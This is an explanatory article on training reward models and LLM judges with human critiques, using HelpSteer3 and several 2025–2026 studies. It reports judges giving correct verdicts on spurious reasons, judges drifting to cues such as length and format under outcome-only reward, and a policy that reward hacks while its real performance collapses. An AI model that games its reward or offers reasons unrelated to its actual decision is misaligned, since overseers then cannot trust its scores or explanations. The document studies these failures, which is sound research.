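# Human critiques as training data for reward models: what they add to preference labels and how far they transfer

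## What is a human critique, and how does it differ from a preference label?

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can make good answers more likely. Developers need one for tasks where no program can check the answer. Tests can check code, for example, but judging a short story or a letter to a friend who has lost a job takes human judgement, which the reward model replaces. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the process into three parts: the language model writes an answer, the reward model evaluates it, and a learning method uses the evaluation to adjust the language model. When the reward model is trained on people's judgements, the process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

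Those judgements are usually recorded as preference labels. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better, sometimes with a degree ("slightly", "much"). A few datasets also include a human critique, in which the annotator gives reasons in a sentence or two of prose. Some papers use the term "natural language feedback" and others "rationale", which *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) defines as a free-text justification of a preference, whether written by an annotator or a model. A human critique is a rationale written by a person.

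### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model gives an answer a single number without explanation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. The paper comes from members of the NVIDIA team that built the dataset behind most of the evidence about critiques. They added a small layer to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to convert the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number, r.

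Annotators supply comparisons, though, and not numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning two scores into the probability of a preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is about 73%. If the annotator did choose A, the training loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31, and the update raises r(A) and lowers r(B) a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the update lowers r(A) and raises r(B) almost three times as strongly. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

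In this calculation, the annotator's judgement determines only which score to subtract from which. (NVIDIA's team used a scaled version of the loss, which gives more weight to pairs with a stronger preference.) The model has to learn from thousands of pairs what the winning answers have in common.

### Judges

A judge, or generative reward model, is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then gives its verdict on which is better. Writing the critique takes time. A scalar model needs about as much computation as generating one token (a word or piece of a word), while Wang and colleagues report that a single judgement by their generative models takes more than 100 times as much.

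The best judges beat the best scalar models on two test sets of answer pairs, by 84.2% to 82.4% on RM-Bench and by 75.1% to 73.7% on JudgeBench. But the judges started from a different model, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. When the team trained a judge on the full dataset from the same Llama model as the scalar ones, it scored only 72.5% on RM-Bench and 53.4% on JudgeBench, against 78.5% and 68.9% for a scalar model with the same starting point and data. So writing a critique first does not help every model, but it seems to help when the model can already reason at length.

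A judge can learn to write critiques without examples to copy. The common method is reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own critiques and is rewarded for those that lead to a good verdict. The simplest such reward is the outcome reward, which *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as 1 if the judge's verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it does not.

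To turn those ones and zeros into updates, most of the work on critiques uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several outputs for the same pair of answers, each output i earns a reward R_i, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of output i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model. NVIDIA's team sampled eight outputs at a time. If six of the eight verdicts match the label, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal.

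Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that the method gives every token of an output the same advantage. Every sentence of a critique therefore shares the credit for the final verdict, and a judge that reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly.

NVIDIA's own experiment used a graded variant of the outcome reward. It subtracted points based on how far the judge's helpfulness scores were from the annotators' scores and how far its ranking of the two answers was from theirs, and it subtracted 100 for output in the wrong format. None of these penalties depended on the wording of the judge's critique, although the dataset also included the annotators' written reasons.

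### One record, with its label and its critiques

*HelpSteer 3*, the page where NVIDIA distributes the data, includes some complete records. Below is a shortened version of one from the code portion.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | After several turns about a Python program that divides jobs between two programmers, the user quotes one line of code and asks for its `<=` to become `<`. |
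| Response 1 | Agrees, prints the whole function with the new sign in place, and thanks the user for pointing out the mistake. |
| Response 2 | Prints the quoted line alone with the new sign, and explains the effect in a sentence. |
| Label | −2, meaning "Response 1 is better than Response 2". All three annotators chose −2. |
| First critique | Response 1 puts the change into the full code, ready for use. Response 2 is technically correct but leaves the user more to do. |
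| Second critique | Response 1 gives the complete corrected code, despite a needless apology. Response 2 shows one line, which is less help in understanding the whole. |
| Third critique | Response 1 does what the prompt asked, and its code works. |

A learner can tell from the label only that Response 1 won by a moderate margin. It could have won for many reasons: it is longer and more polite, it opens by agreeing with the user, and it contains more code. The first two critiques narrow these down by identifying completeness as the deciding property and placing the fault in Response 2, which stopped at one line. They also give some idea of how much different properties mattered, since each mentions a point in Response 2's favour that did not change the decision (Response 2 is correct, and Response 1 apologises unnecessarily).

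The third critique is much less useful. It credits Response 1 with being accurate, but the first annotator also called Response 2 accurate. A critique in another record from the same source is even less useful because it adds almost nothing to the label. The annotator justifies a score of −1 only by saying that Response 1 "needs some improvements but is closer to the expected result".

A critique also covers only what its author noticed or thought worth writing down. In the record above, the user quotes a line that does not occur in the program under discussion, and none of the three annotators mentions the mismatch. It probably arose because NVIDIA's team replaced ChatGPT's turns in the original conversations with turns from other models, which they admit can produce unnatural exchanges.

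A human critique can include a point against the preferred answer, which a preference label can't record. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reproduces a HelpSteer3 record in which a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the idea of playing in advance. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 model to sort the annotators' reasons into separate points. Three are against the losing answer, which left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over the limit. The fourth is against the winning answer, which left out the idea of playing in advance.

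Mikhailov and colleagues found such conflicts in 225 of 2,205 pairs of answers, or 10.2%. Annotators compared the answers separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and in these 225 pairs each answer won on at least one criterion. An overall label for such a pair records which answer was preferred, but not that the criteria favored different answers.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If a learner would already guess the choice correctly nine times in ten, the label adds about 0.47 bits on average. A rating on a seven-step scale, such as HelpSteer3's, can carry up to 2.8 bits. A critique of twenty or thirty words can carry far more, but much of the text may be padding, repeat the label, or concern things the learner could have found without help. Experiments are needed to determine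 how much of it improves a judge.

### What HelpSteer3-Preference contains

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs of answers in four domains: general, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), code and multilingual. The prompts come from conversations that chatbot users had shared, and two of 17 models answered each prompt. The code pairs span 14 programming languages, and the multilingual pairs span 13 natural languages other than English. NVIDIA sets aside 5% of the pairs for validation, which leaves 38,459 for training.

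Each record contains the domain, the language, the conversation so far, the two answers, an overall preference, and a score with reasons from each of up to three annotators. Scores run from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). Annotators could not choose a tie, but the overall preference is the average of their scores, rounded to a whole number, so it can be 0 when annotators with weak preferences disagree. Wang and colleagues include those pairs in the release but leave them out when training reward models.

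Under the guidelines, a critique should be one or two sentences long (10 to 50 words), without lists, vague statements or "I think". It must open by stating the preference in a set phrase, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". The label can therefore be recovered from the critique, but not vice versa, and much of a short critique repeats the label.

To see which qualities the reasons mentioned, NVIDIA's team searched them for related words, such as "accurate" or "missing" for correctness and "concise" or "detailed" for length and detail.

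| Domain | Pairs | Average critique, in characters | Mention correctness | Mention clarity or structure | Mention length or detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 228 | 49.4% | 50.0% | 31.3% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 223 | 62.4% | 56.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | 8,857 | 247 | 55.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 144 | 41.9% | 39.1% | 21.7% |
| All | 40,476 | 215 | 49.4% | 49.5% | 31.2% |

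The shares are low estimates, since an annotator can fault an answer's accuracy without using any word on the list, but the differences between domains are still informative. Annotators mention correctness most often in STEM. The multilingual critiques are by far the shortest, so any method that learns from critiques has less text to learn from there.

The dataset is easy to use without any of this text. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) is a small program that prepares the data for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It reduces each record to a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, which keeps the one-bit label but drops the strength of the preference and every written reason.

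Mikhailov and colleagues list 17 resources for evaluating or training judges and reward models, and only four contain reasons written by people: HelpSteer2-Preference (7,118 pairs), HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of 1,000 pairs derived from HelpSteer3, and their own PRIMEAPE. HelpSteer3-Preference is by far the largest, which partly explains why so many experiments rely on it.

### Other data under the same name, and other uses of critiques

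The name HelpSteer3 also covers a different kind of data, collected for revising answers (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *HelpSteer3*, 2025). In the feedback portion (40,821 samples), annotators comment on each answer separately in 2 to 10 sentences and may not mention the other answer. In the edit portion (14,461 samples), different people rewrite an answer using those comments. Another 3,274 samples pair an edit that follows the comments with one that does not.

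The two kinds of comment are easy to confuse because HelpSteer3-Preference reuses the prompts and answers of the feedback portion. The same answer can have a long comment on its own merits in one file and a short comparison with its rival in the other. The long comment suits an editor, which needs to know where the mistakes are. Wang and colleagues point out that a low mark for factual correctness does not show where the error is in an answer of thousands of words. The short comparison suits a judge, which needs to know which difference between the two answers should decide the choice.

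Training a judge is one of several uses for a critique, and success at one use is weak evidence about the others. In NVIDIA's revision system, for example, one model comments on a draft and another rewrites it. This raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 84.9 to 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts. The gain came from improving answers at the time of use, so it doesn't show whether human critiques make a judge's verdicts more accurate.

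Critiques can also help a person evaluate an answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) studies this use. A model writes the critique and a person reads it before judging the answer, which reverses the roles in HelpSteer3-Preference.

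## What goes wrong when a judge is trained on preference labels alone?

A judge that chooses between two answers at random is right half the time, and each correct verdict earns the full outcome reward. In mathematics, by contrast, a model that can't solve an equation almost never guesses the right number, so a correct answer is good evidence of a sound solution. Wang and colleagues start from this contrast in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which introduces their RM-NLHF method. They point out that developers who train models on mathematics often delete multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions, to make guessing harder. Comparisons of two answers can't be rewritten this way, because choosing between the two is the task.

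A toy model illustrates how large the problem might be. Suppose a judge finds the true reason for a preference with probability p and always gives the right verdict when it does. Otherwise it guesses.

accuracy = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

share of correct verdicts reached by guessing = ((1 − p)/2) / ((1 + p)/2) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Suppose a judge knows which of two answers is better half the time and guesses at random otherwise. It will be right 75% of the time, and 33% of its correct verdicts will be guesses. If it knows 80% of the time, it will be right 90% of the time, and 11% of its correct verdicts will be guesses. If it had to pick from 1,000 possible answers and knew the right one half the time, only about one correct verdict in a thousand would be a guess.

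Suppose this judge is trained with GRPO and writes eight critiques of one pair. Four find the real flaw and four guess, and two of the guesses are right. Six of the eight verdicts are then correct, as in the earlier GRPO example, so the two lucky guesses get the same +0.58 as the sound critiques. The two wrong guesses get −1.73 each, so guessing averages about −0.58. The outcome reward therefore discourages random guessing in the long run, but it can't discourage a shortcut that is right more often than the judge's current reasoning. If the longer answer wins 65% of comparisons and the judge is right only 60% of the time, picking the longer answer gets more reward on average, and training will tend to strengthen that habit.

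### How often a right verdict comes with a wrong reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called spurious correctness, in which the judge's verdict is correct but its critique misses or misstates the real reason. In the paper's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A sympathises and offers some bulleted advice. Response B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers A, but its reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan, whereas the reference reason is that A is kind and B is cold.

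Three studies from 2026 measured how common this is, and all three used pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference (HelpSteer3 for short).

In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues tested a range of models on two tasks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Google's gemini-2.5-pro checked both the final answer and the working against a reference solution. Correct answers with invalid working were extremely rare for every model. On the HelpSteer3 validation pairs, a simple rule checked the verdict, and gemini-2.5-pro compared the judge's critique with the human ones. Of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, an open judge trained with the outcome reward, 44.24% came with a flawed critique. The figure was 33.62% for Anthropic's claude-3.7-sonnet and 26.10% for gemini-2.5-pro itself. Sound critiques with wrong verdicts were uncommon.

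One of their examples compares two short answers on the causes of the French Revolution. The judge prefers Response A for its structure and says both answers are factually correct. The human critic also prefers A, but because B gets the history wrong, for instance by blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The outcome reward would reinforce the judge's false claim that both answers are correct, because the judge chose the same answer as the human.

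*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a finer measure called rationale consistency, which compares a judge's reasons with those of human annotators. Wang and colleagues sampled 250 pairs from each of HelpSteer3's four domains and had GPT-5 split the annotators' reasons into separate points, leaving out vague and repeated ones. They kept only pairs with three to seven points, for a total of 1,000 pairs averaging 4.37 points each. The judge lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict. Qwen3 Plus then matches each human point with at most one of the judge's reasons and scores the match from 0 (absent, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully made).

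rationale consistency = average over pairs of (sum of match scores / number of human points)

The one-to-one rule stops a judge from covering several human points with one broad remark. Vague remarks also lose points. For one pair of fan-fiction stories, the annotators objected that one story gives a dragon the name of an existing character, Hinata. Google's gemini-2.0-flash wrote only that the story "has a Hinata dragon", which scored 0.25. It missed the annotators' other two points, so its score for the pair was 0.25/3, or 8.3%, although its verdict was right.

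The best of the 19 models scored only around 0.4. Verdict accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, but some models with similar accuracy differed widely in rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3-mini was nearly as accurate as o3, yet its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The pair of advertisements for Tips, described earlier, shows the difference. Both models chose the right answer. o3-mini praised its emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which stated that the ads were under 100 characters. It didn't check the lengths, and it matched none of the four human points. o3 did check them, noted that the losing answer never named the product, and acknowledged that the winning answer left out the idea of playing in advance. It matched three of the four human points (75%), missing only the complaint about hashtags.

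Wang and colleagues call the pattern in o3-mini "deceptive alignment", by which they mean that the judge picks the right label for the wrong reasons. This is the same thing as spurious correctness. The term is unfortunate because in AI safety it usually refers to a model that behaves well in training as a strategy, so that it can pursue other goals later. Their study contains no evidence of such a strategy.

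The third measurement, from R-Align, covers three benchmarks and uses one reference critique per pair of responses. For HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro merge the annotators' reasons into one critique. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have only labels, so Gemini-3-Pro wrote a justification for each label. The same model then identified the decisive factors in each reference and graded the judge's critique "correct" or "incorrect" based on whether it explicitly named them. Remarks such as "A is more detailed than B" do not pass when the reference names a specific fault.

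spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose critique fails the check / all correct verdicts

The table gives a selection of their results in percent.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
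| Claude-Sonnet-4.5-thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than six points in this table, while spurious correctness varies by more than fifty. Lai and colleagues find that stronger models do better, and that models that reason at length before answering do better than their quicker versions. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception, since spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 is 24.9% for its quick version and 29.5% for its reasoning version.

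The toy model helps interpret the last two rows. RRM-32B, another open judge trained with the outcome reward, gives a right verdict with a matching reason on 30.6% of the HelpSteer3 pairs. On the remaining 69.4%, its verdict is still right about 64% of the time, clearly better than chance. The same calculation for Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, gives 53%, which is close to chance. So RRM-32B seems to be doing more than guessing when it misses the reference reason. It may be using a shortcut that often works, or good reasons that the reference lacks.

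For Gemini-3-Pro the toy model breaks down. Its accuracy would imply that 28% of its correct verdicts are guesses, but Lai and colleagues measured 5.6%. Most of its wrong verdicts can't be failed guesses, then, or there would be about as many lucky ones. More likely it has definite reasons and disagrees with the annotators. (It also wrote the references and did the grading, so its own row deserves little weight.)

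### What training does to the critiques

Testing whether training on labels produces high rates of spurious correctness requires comparing the same model before and after training, because high rates in finished judges could have been present beforehand.

In the rationale-consistency study, Wang and colleagues trained one judge with the outcome reward alone and another with a reward that also depended on the judge's reasons, keeping the rest of the training the same. The outcome rewards of the two runs rose almost identically, but the outcome-only judge's rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 before training to 0.2108 after. On 207 creative-writing pairs with a different group of annotators, it fell from 0.2385 to 0.1677.

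Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 tag each of the judge's reasons for common faults. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% before training to 61.97% after outcome-only training. Remarks about length, format or tone also became more common, as did claims that nobody could check against the two answers. The researchers' explanation is that careful checking adds little to the chance of reward, so the judge replaces it with easier cues that earn about as much. The identical reward curves fit that explanation well, and a developer who watched only those curves would not have noticed the change.

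R-Align's results are less uniform. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with the outcome reward, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Spurious correctness rose by almost nine points on each of the other two benchmarks. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, and rose by one or two points on the other two. Training on labels alone can evidently make a judge's reasons much worse, but the effect varies.

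*Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) also suggests how little accuracy reveals. Wu trained scalar reward models on an older preference dataset after randomly swapping a share of the labels. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 50% left no information in the labels, and the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model that learns nothing useful from its labels may therefore score by a surface feature such as length rather than at random.

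### A policy that collapsed

These problems matter even when the judge's verdicts on a benchmark are right, because the judge is used to train another model, the policy, which produces answers unlike those in the benchmark as it trains. If the judge scores bulleted lists higher, and bulleted lists happen to go with good answers in the test data, its accuracy looks fine. The policy can then learn to write bulleted lists without giving good answers.

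Lai and colleagues looked for this effect using two judges with nearly equal accuracy. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B score 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE-Preference. Each judge supervised the training of a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, the policy, under the same settings. The prompts came from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer that a third model had already written. The policy received +1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost. An answer that was much longer than the reference (by 40% to 60%, depending on the reference's length) lost automatically, so the policy could not win by length alone.

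The reward rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues also tested the policies at intervals on general chat, science and mathematics, code, and instruction following. The policy trained with rewards from Qwen3-14B kept improving, and its average score rose from 53.9 before training to 59.1 at the end. The average score of the policy trained with rewards from RRM-32B collapsed while its reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

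They attribute the collapse to spurious correctness, which was much higher for RRM-32B on all three benchmarks. But RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size, training data and ancestry, and any of these could be the cause, so comparing these two judges can't establish that explanation. The comparison does show that judges with similar label accuracy can produce different policies.

Model lineage is a serious rival explanation. RRM-32B was trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, while Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, includes reinforcement learning runs with 17 scalar reward models and one starting policy. Reward models that shared the policy's lineage produced about equally good policies, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. When a reward model came from a different starting model, results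 dropped sharply, and some of the top scorers often failed to improve the policy at all. Mismatched training prompts also hurt the results. The finding may not carry over from scalar models to judges, but it fits RRM-32B's situation rather closely.

R-Align's other runs offer a better-controlled comparison, but they give little support to the claim that spurious correctness in the judge makes the policy worse. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, outcome-only training raised spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 by 6.9 points, yet the resulting policy scored 59.4, against 59.1 under the untrained judge. With Qwen3-8B, spurious correctness fell slightly and the policy got slightly worse (57.6 against 58.1). Both results run opposite to the claim's prediction, though the differences in policy scores are small enough to be noise.

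Lai and colleagues also report that, across seven judges, the resulting policy's average score correlates at only 0.366 with the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3, but at 0.947 with the share of pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reason right. The low correlation for accuracy is mostly due to RRM-32B, the one judge whose policy collapsed. Without it, the correlations are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure, and six judges are too few to tell them apart. To find the cause, one would start from a single model and vary only the reward for its reasons, as several groups have done with training methods that reward good critiques.

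### Does a mismatch mean a bad critique?

In all three measurements, a judge counts as wrong when its reasons differ from a reference. But a human critique in HelpSteer3 is only one or two sentences long, and one answer can be better than another in many ways. In the earlier code example, two annotators cited the completeness of Response 1 and the third cited only its working code. A judge that gave the third annotator's reason would be counted wrong if either of the other two critiques were the reference.

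NVIDIA's filtering narrows the reference further. Wang and colleagues report that three to five people annotated each pair, and that the team kept the three annotations whose scores agreed most. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also discards an outlier's reasons along with the score, even if that person had spotted something real.

The scoring rule can also punish a judge for being thorough. Wang and colleagues chose for RM-NLHF a score called F1, which combines precision (how many of the judge's main arguments appear in the human critique) with recall (how many of the human arguments the judge found):

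F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In training, a critique counts as sound if its F1 exceeds 0.5, and the measurement seems to use the same cut-off. If the human critique names a fatal error, only that error counts as a human argument. A judge that finds the fatal error and adds two other weighty points has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of exactly 0.5, so its critique fails. The researchers checked the rule against their own reading of 49 critiques. With gemini-2.5-pro as the scorer, it agreed with them on 45 (92%). This is reassuring, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 81% and 97%.

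The measured rate of spurious correctness, meaning correct verdicts with flawed critiques, depends heavily on how a study grades the critiques. On HelpSteer3, gemini-2.5-pro has a flawed critique behind 26.10% of its correct verdicts in the RM-NLHF study and 12.4% in R-Align. RM-NLHF compares the judge's critique with the annotators' own short critiques and penalizes extra arguments. R-Align compares it with a fuller, merged reference and requires only that it name the decisive factors. Neither figure is definitive, so rankings within one study are safer to use than levels, and levels from different studies should not be compared directly.

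Lai and colleagues concede that a pair may have several valid reasons, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models match the references so often. GPT-5-thinking's results on HelpSteer3 partly support this. It did not write the references, yet it fails to match them on only 11.7% of its correct verdicts, so valid alternatives can account for at most that share. The argument is less convincing for weaker judges, which might notice true but secondary faults more often. People also graded 53 critiques by Qwen3-14B, and Gemini-3-Pro's decisions agreed well with theirs (an F1 of 0.90), but this tested whether a critique matches the reference, not whether the reference is complete.

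Rationale consistency also has limits. GPT-5 was told to keep only faults when splitting up the human reasons, so a judge that correctly explains what the better answer did well may get no credit for it. A judge can list at most five reasons, which caps its score at 5/7, or 71%, on a pair with seven human points. The best models' score of around 0.4 would be easier to interpret alongside an additional human annotator's score on the same lists, since people don't fully match one another either. The models' rankings seem more reliable than their exact scores. The scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen3 Plus as the matcher (R² = 0.983), and the order of the models was similar on the creative-writing pairs (a rank correlation of 0.85).

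A deeper worry is that the reasons annotators give may not be the real reasons for their choices. Wu had 50 online annotators choose between pairs of answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many justified an answer they had not picked. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown a rival answer that calls Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". HelpSteer3's annotators were better placed to explain their choices because they were trained, many were specialists, and they had to begin each critique by stating their preference. Even so, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why its writer preferred an answer.

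In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave language models pairs of summaries to judge and varied only the labels attached to them, such as which summary came from a language model. The labels were true in some trials and swapped, meaningless or absent in others. The texts never changed, so a judge that relied on them should have given the same verdict and reasons each time. Instead, both shifted substantially towards the labels. A judge could therefore match every point a human makes and still have reached its verdict some other way.

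Changing the answers can show what decided a judge's preference, which comparing one text with another can't. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses this approach to explain a reward model's preferences, looking for features that a small edit could add or remove, including shortcuts such as needless length or a confident tone. In the example of the user who froze during a presentation, the test would be to remove the bullets from Response A and run the judge again. If it still prefers A, the bullets didn't decide its preference, whatever reason its critique gave.

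## How is a written critique turned into a training signal?

A preference label can be used directly in a training formula, but a critique is prose, so developers first have to decide what a model should learn from it. The simplest case is a dataset in which every pair of answers has its own human critique. With such a dataset, developers can train a model to reproduce the annotators' critiques, reduce the critiques to yes-or-no statements about each answer, or have a judge model write its own critiques and reward it when they agree with the human ones.

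### Copying the annotators

Imitation is ordinary fine-tuning. The model reads the prompt and the answers, predicts the human critique one token at a time, and incurs a loss for every token:

loss = −Σ ln P(next token of the human critique | prompt, answers, critique so far)

If the annotator's next word was "incomplete" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. The loss is the same whether the model's first choice was "unfinished" or "excellent", because the formula uses only the probability of the annotator's word and doesn't account for meaning.

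Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used this method at OpenAI to criticize summaries. People wrote down flaws in a model's summaries, and a new model learned to write such critiques. One critique points out that a summary about a medieval kingdom should mention that the kingdom is in a video game. Labelers who could read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The same model also learned to say whether a summary had any flaws, so the researchers could compare the flaws it detected with the ones it described. They found no clear sign that larger models were closer to describing all the flaws they detected. A model can apparently learn to write like an annotator and still leave out flaws it can detect.

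For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected existing critiques from Stack Exchange and Reddit threads, treating the post as the question, a comment as the answer and a reply to the comment as the critique. Many replies are jokes or further questions, so the team kept those that contained words such as "wrong" or "agree", and those after which the author had edited the answer. As a rough check on truth, a reply that called an answer wrong had to have a higher vote score than the answer. The team added 1,317 examples from expert annotators and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters. Human raters judged its critiques to be about as good as ChatGPT's. But a model trained to imitate critiques learns their tone as well as their content, and one training example from Stack Overflow tells the other person that they are "obviously wrong".

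NVIDIA's feedback model, which comments on drafts in the revision system described earlier, is a larger and tidier version of the same idea. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the long comments in HelpSteer3's feedback portion, which cover 81,642 answers. They kept three comments per answer so that the model would learn several acceptable ways to criticize the same text rather than overfit to one.

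It is hard to tell whether the trained critic helps by itself. With the trained critic and a trained editor, a 70-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard rose from 85.0 to 87.0. The same model scored 84.6 when it criticized and edited its own answers, and 85.4 when it edited them using the trained critic's comments. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Many of the trained critic's comments, like many in its training data, described an answer without suggesting any improvement, so the team had to generate 16 comments to get about four with constructive criticism.

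None of these three models chose between two answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning to imitate annotators' written reasons makes a model better at choosing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs of answers to write an annotator's reasons and then the verdict, and compared it with models trained on the same pairs without the reasons. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons. Its "Chat-Hard" category requires fine distinctions between good answers, and its "Reasoning" category covers mathematics and code.

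| What the model learned to produce | RewardBench, overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| The reasons, then the verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| The verdict alone | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| A score, with the Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |

Training the judge to write reasons made it less accurate overall than training it on the verdict alone. Most of the drop was in mathematics and code, while the reasons may have helped slightly on Chat-Hard. One likely explanation is that annotators write down what they found but not how they checked it, so a model trained on "Response 2 has the wrong total" learns to make such claims without doing the sum. Another is that the loss weights every word equally, although only one or two words in a critique state the verdict. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It suggests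 that a single critique is a poor training target, because the score fell from 88.1 to 86.1 when the model was trained on one annotator's reasons per pair instead of up to three.

### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

A second NVIDIA method keeps the content of the comments but not their wording. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, starts from the same long comments. It uses DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, to turn each comment into a list of principles, each marked "yes", "no" or "partially". In one example, `<=` had become `<` in a program, as in the record shown earlier. The annotator was pleased that the answer followed the user's requirements but wanted a note beside the changed line. This yields a "yes" for following the requirements and a "no" for including inline comments.

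DeepSeek-V3 often invented principles in early trials, so the team made it quote the passage that supported each one. They discarded the 2.2% of principles whose quotation did not resemble anything in the comment. They also removed every "partially" label (13.8%), because it could mean 25% or 75%.

The last filter was much stricter, keeping a principle only if each of the other annotators had made a similar one. It measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings, such as "accuracy" and "correctness", get similar numbers. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles passed, or 33,000 after merging the three annotators' versions. Three volunteers then compared 126 of them with the original comments, and the majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

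The surviving examples are reliable, but they keep little of what the annotators wrote. More than half of the principles are a single word, most commonly clarity, accuracy or relevance. "Accuracy: no" shows that an answer contains a mistake but not where it is. The consensus filter also removes any fault that only one annotator noticed, even if no other annotator checked for it.

The reward model reads a prompt, one answer and one principle, and learns to predict "Yes" or "No". Its score is

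reward = ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)

so an answer with an 80% chance of "Yes" and a 20% chance of "No" gets 1.39. To compare two answers, one scores each on the same principle and picks the higher. The model never sees the two side by side, which rules out a bias towards whichever answer comes first.

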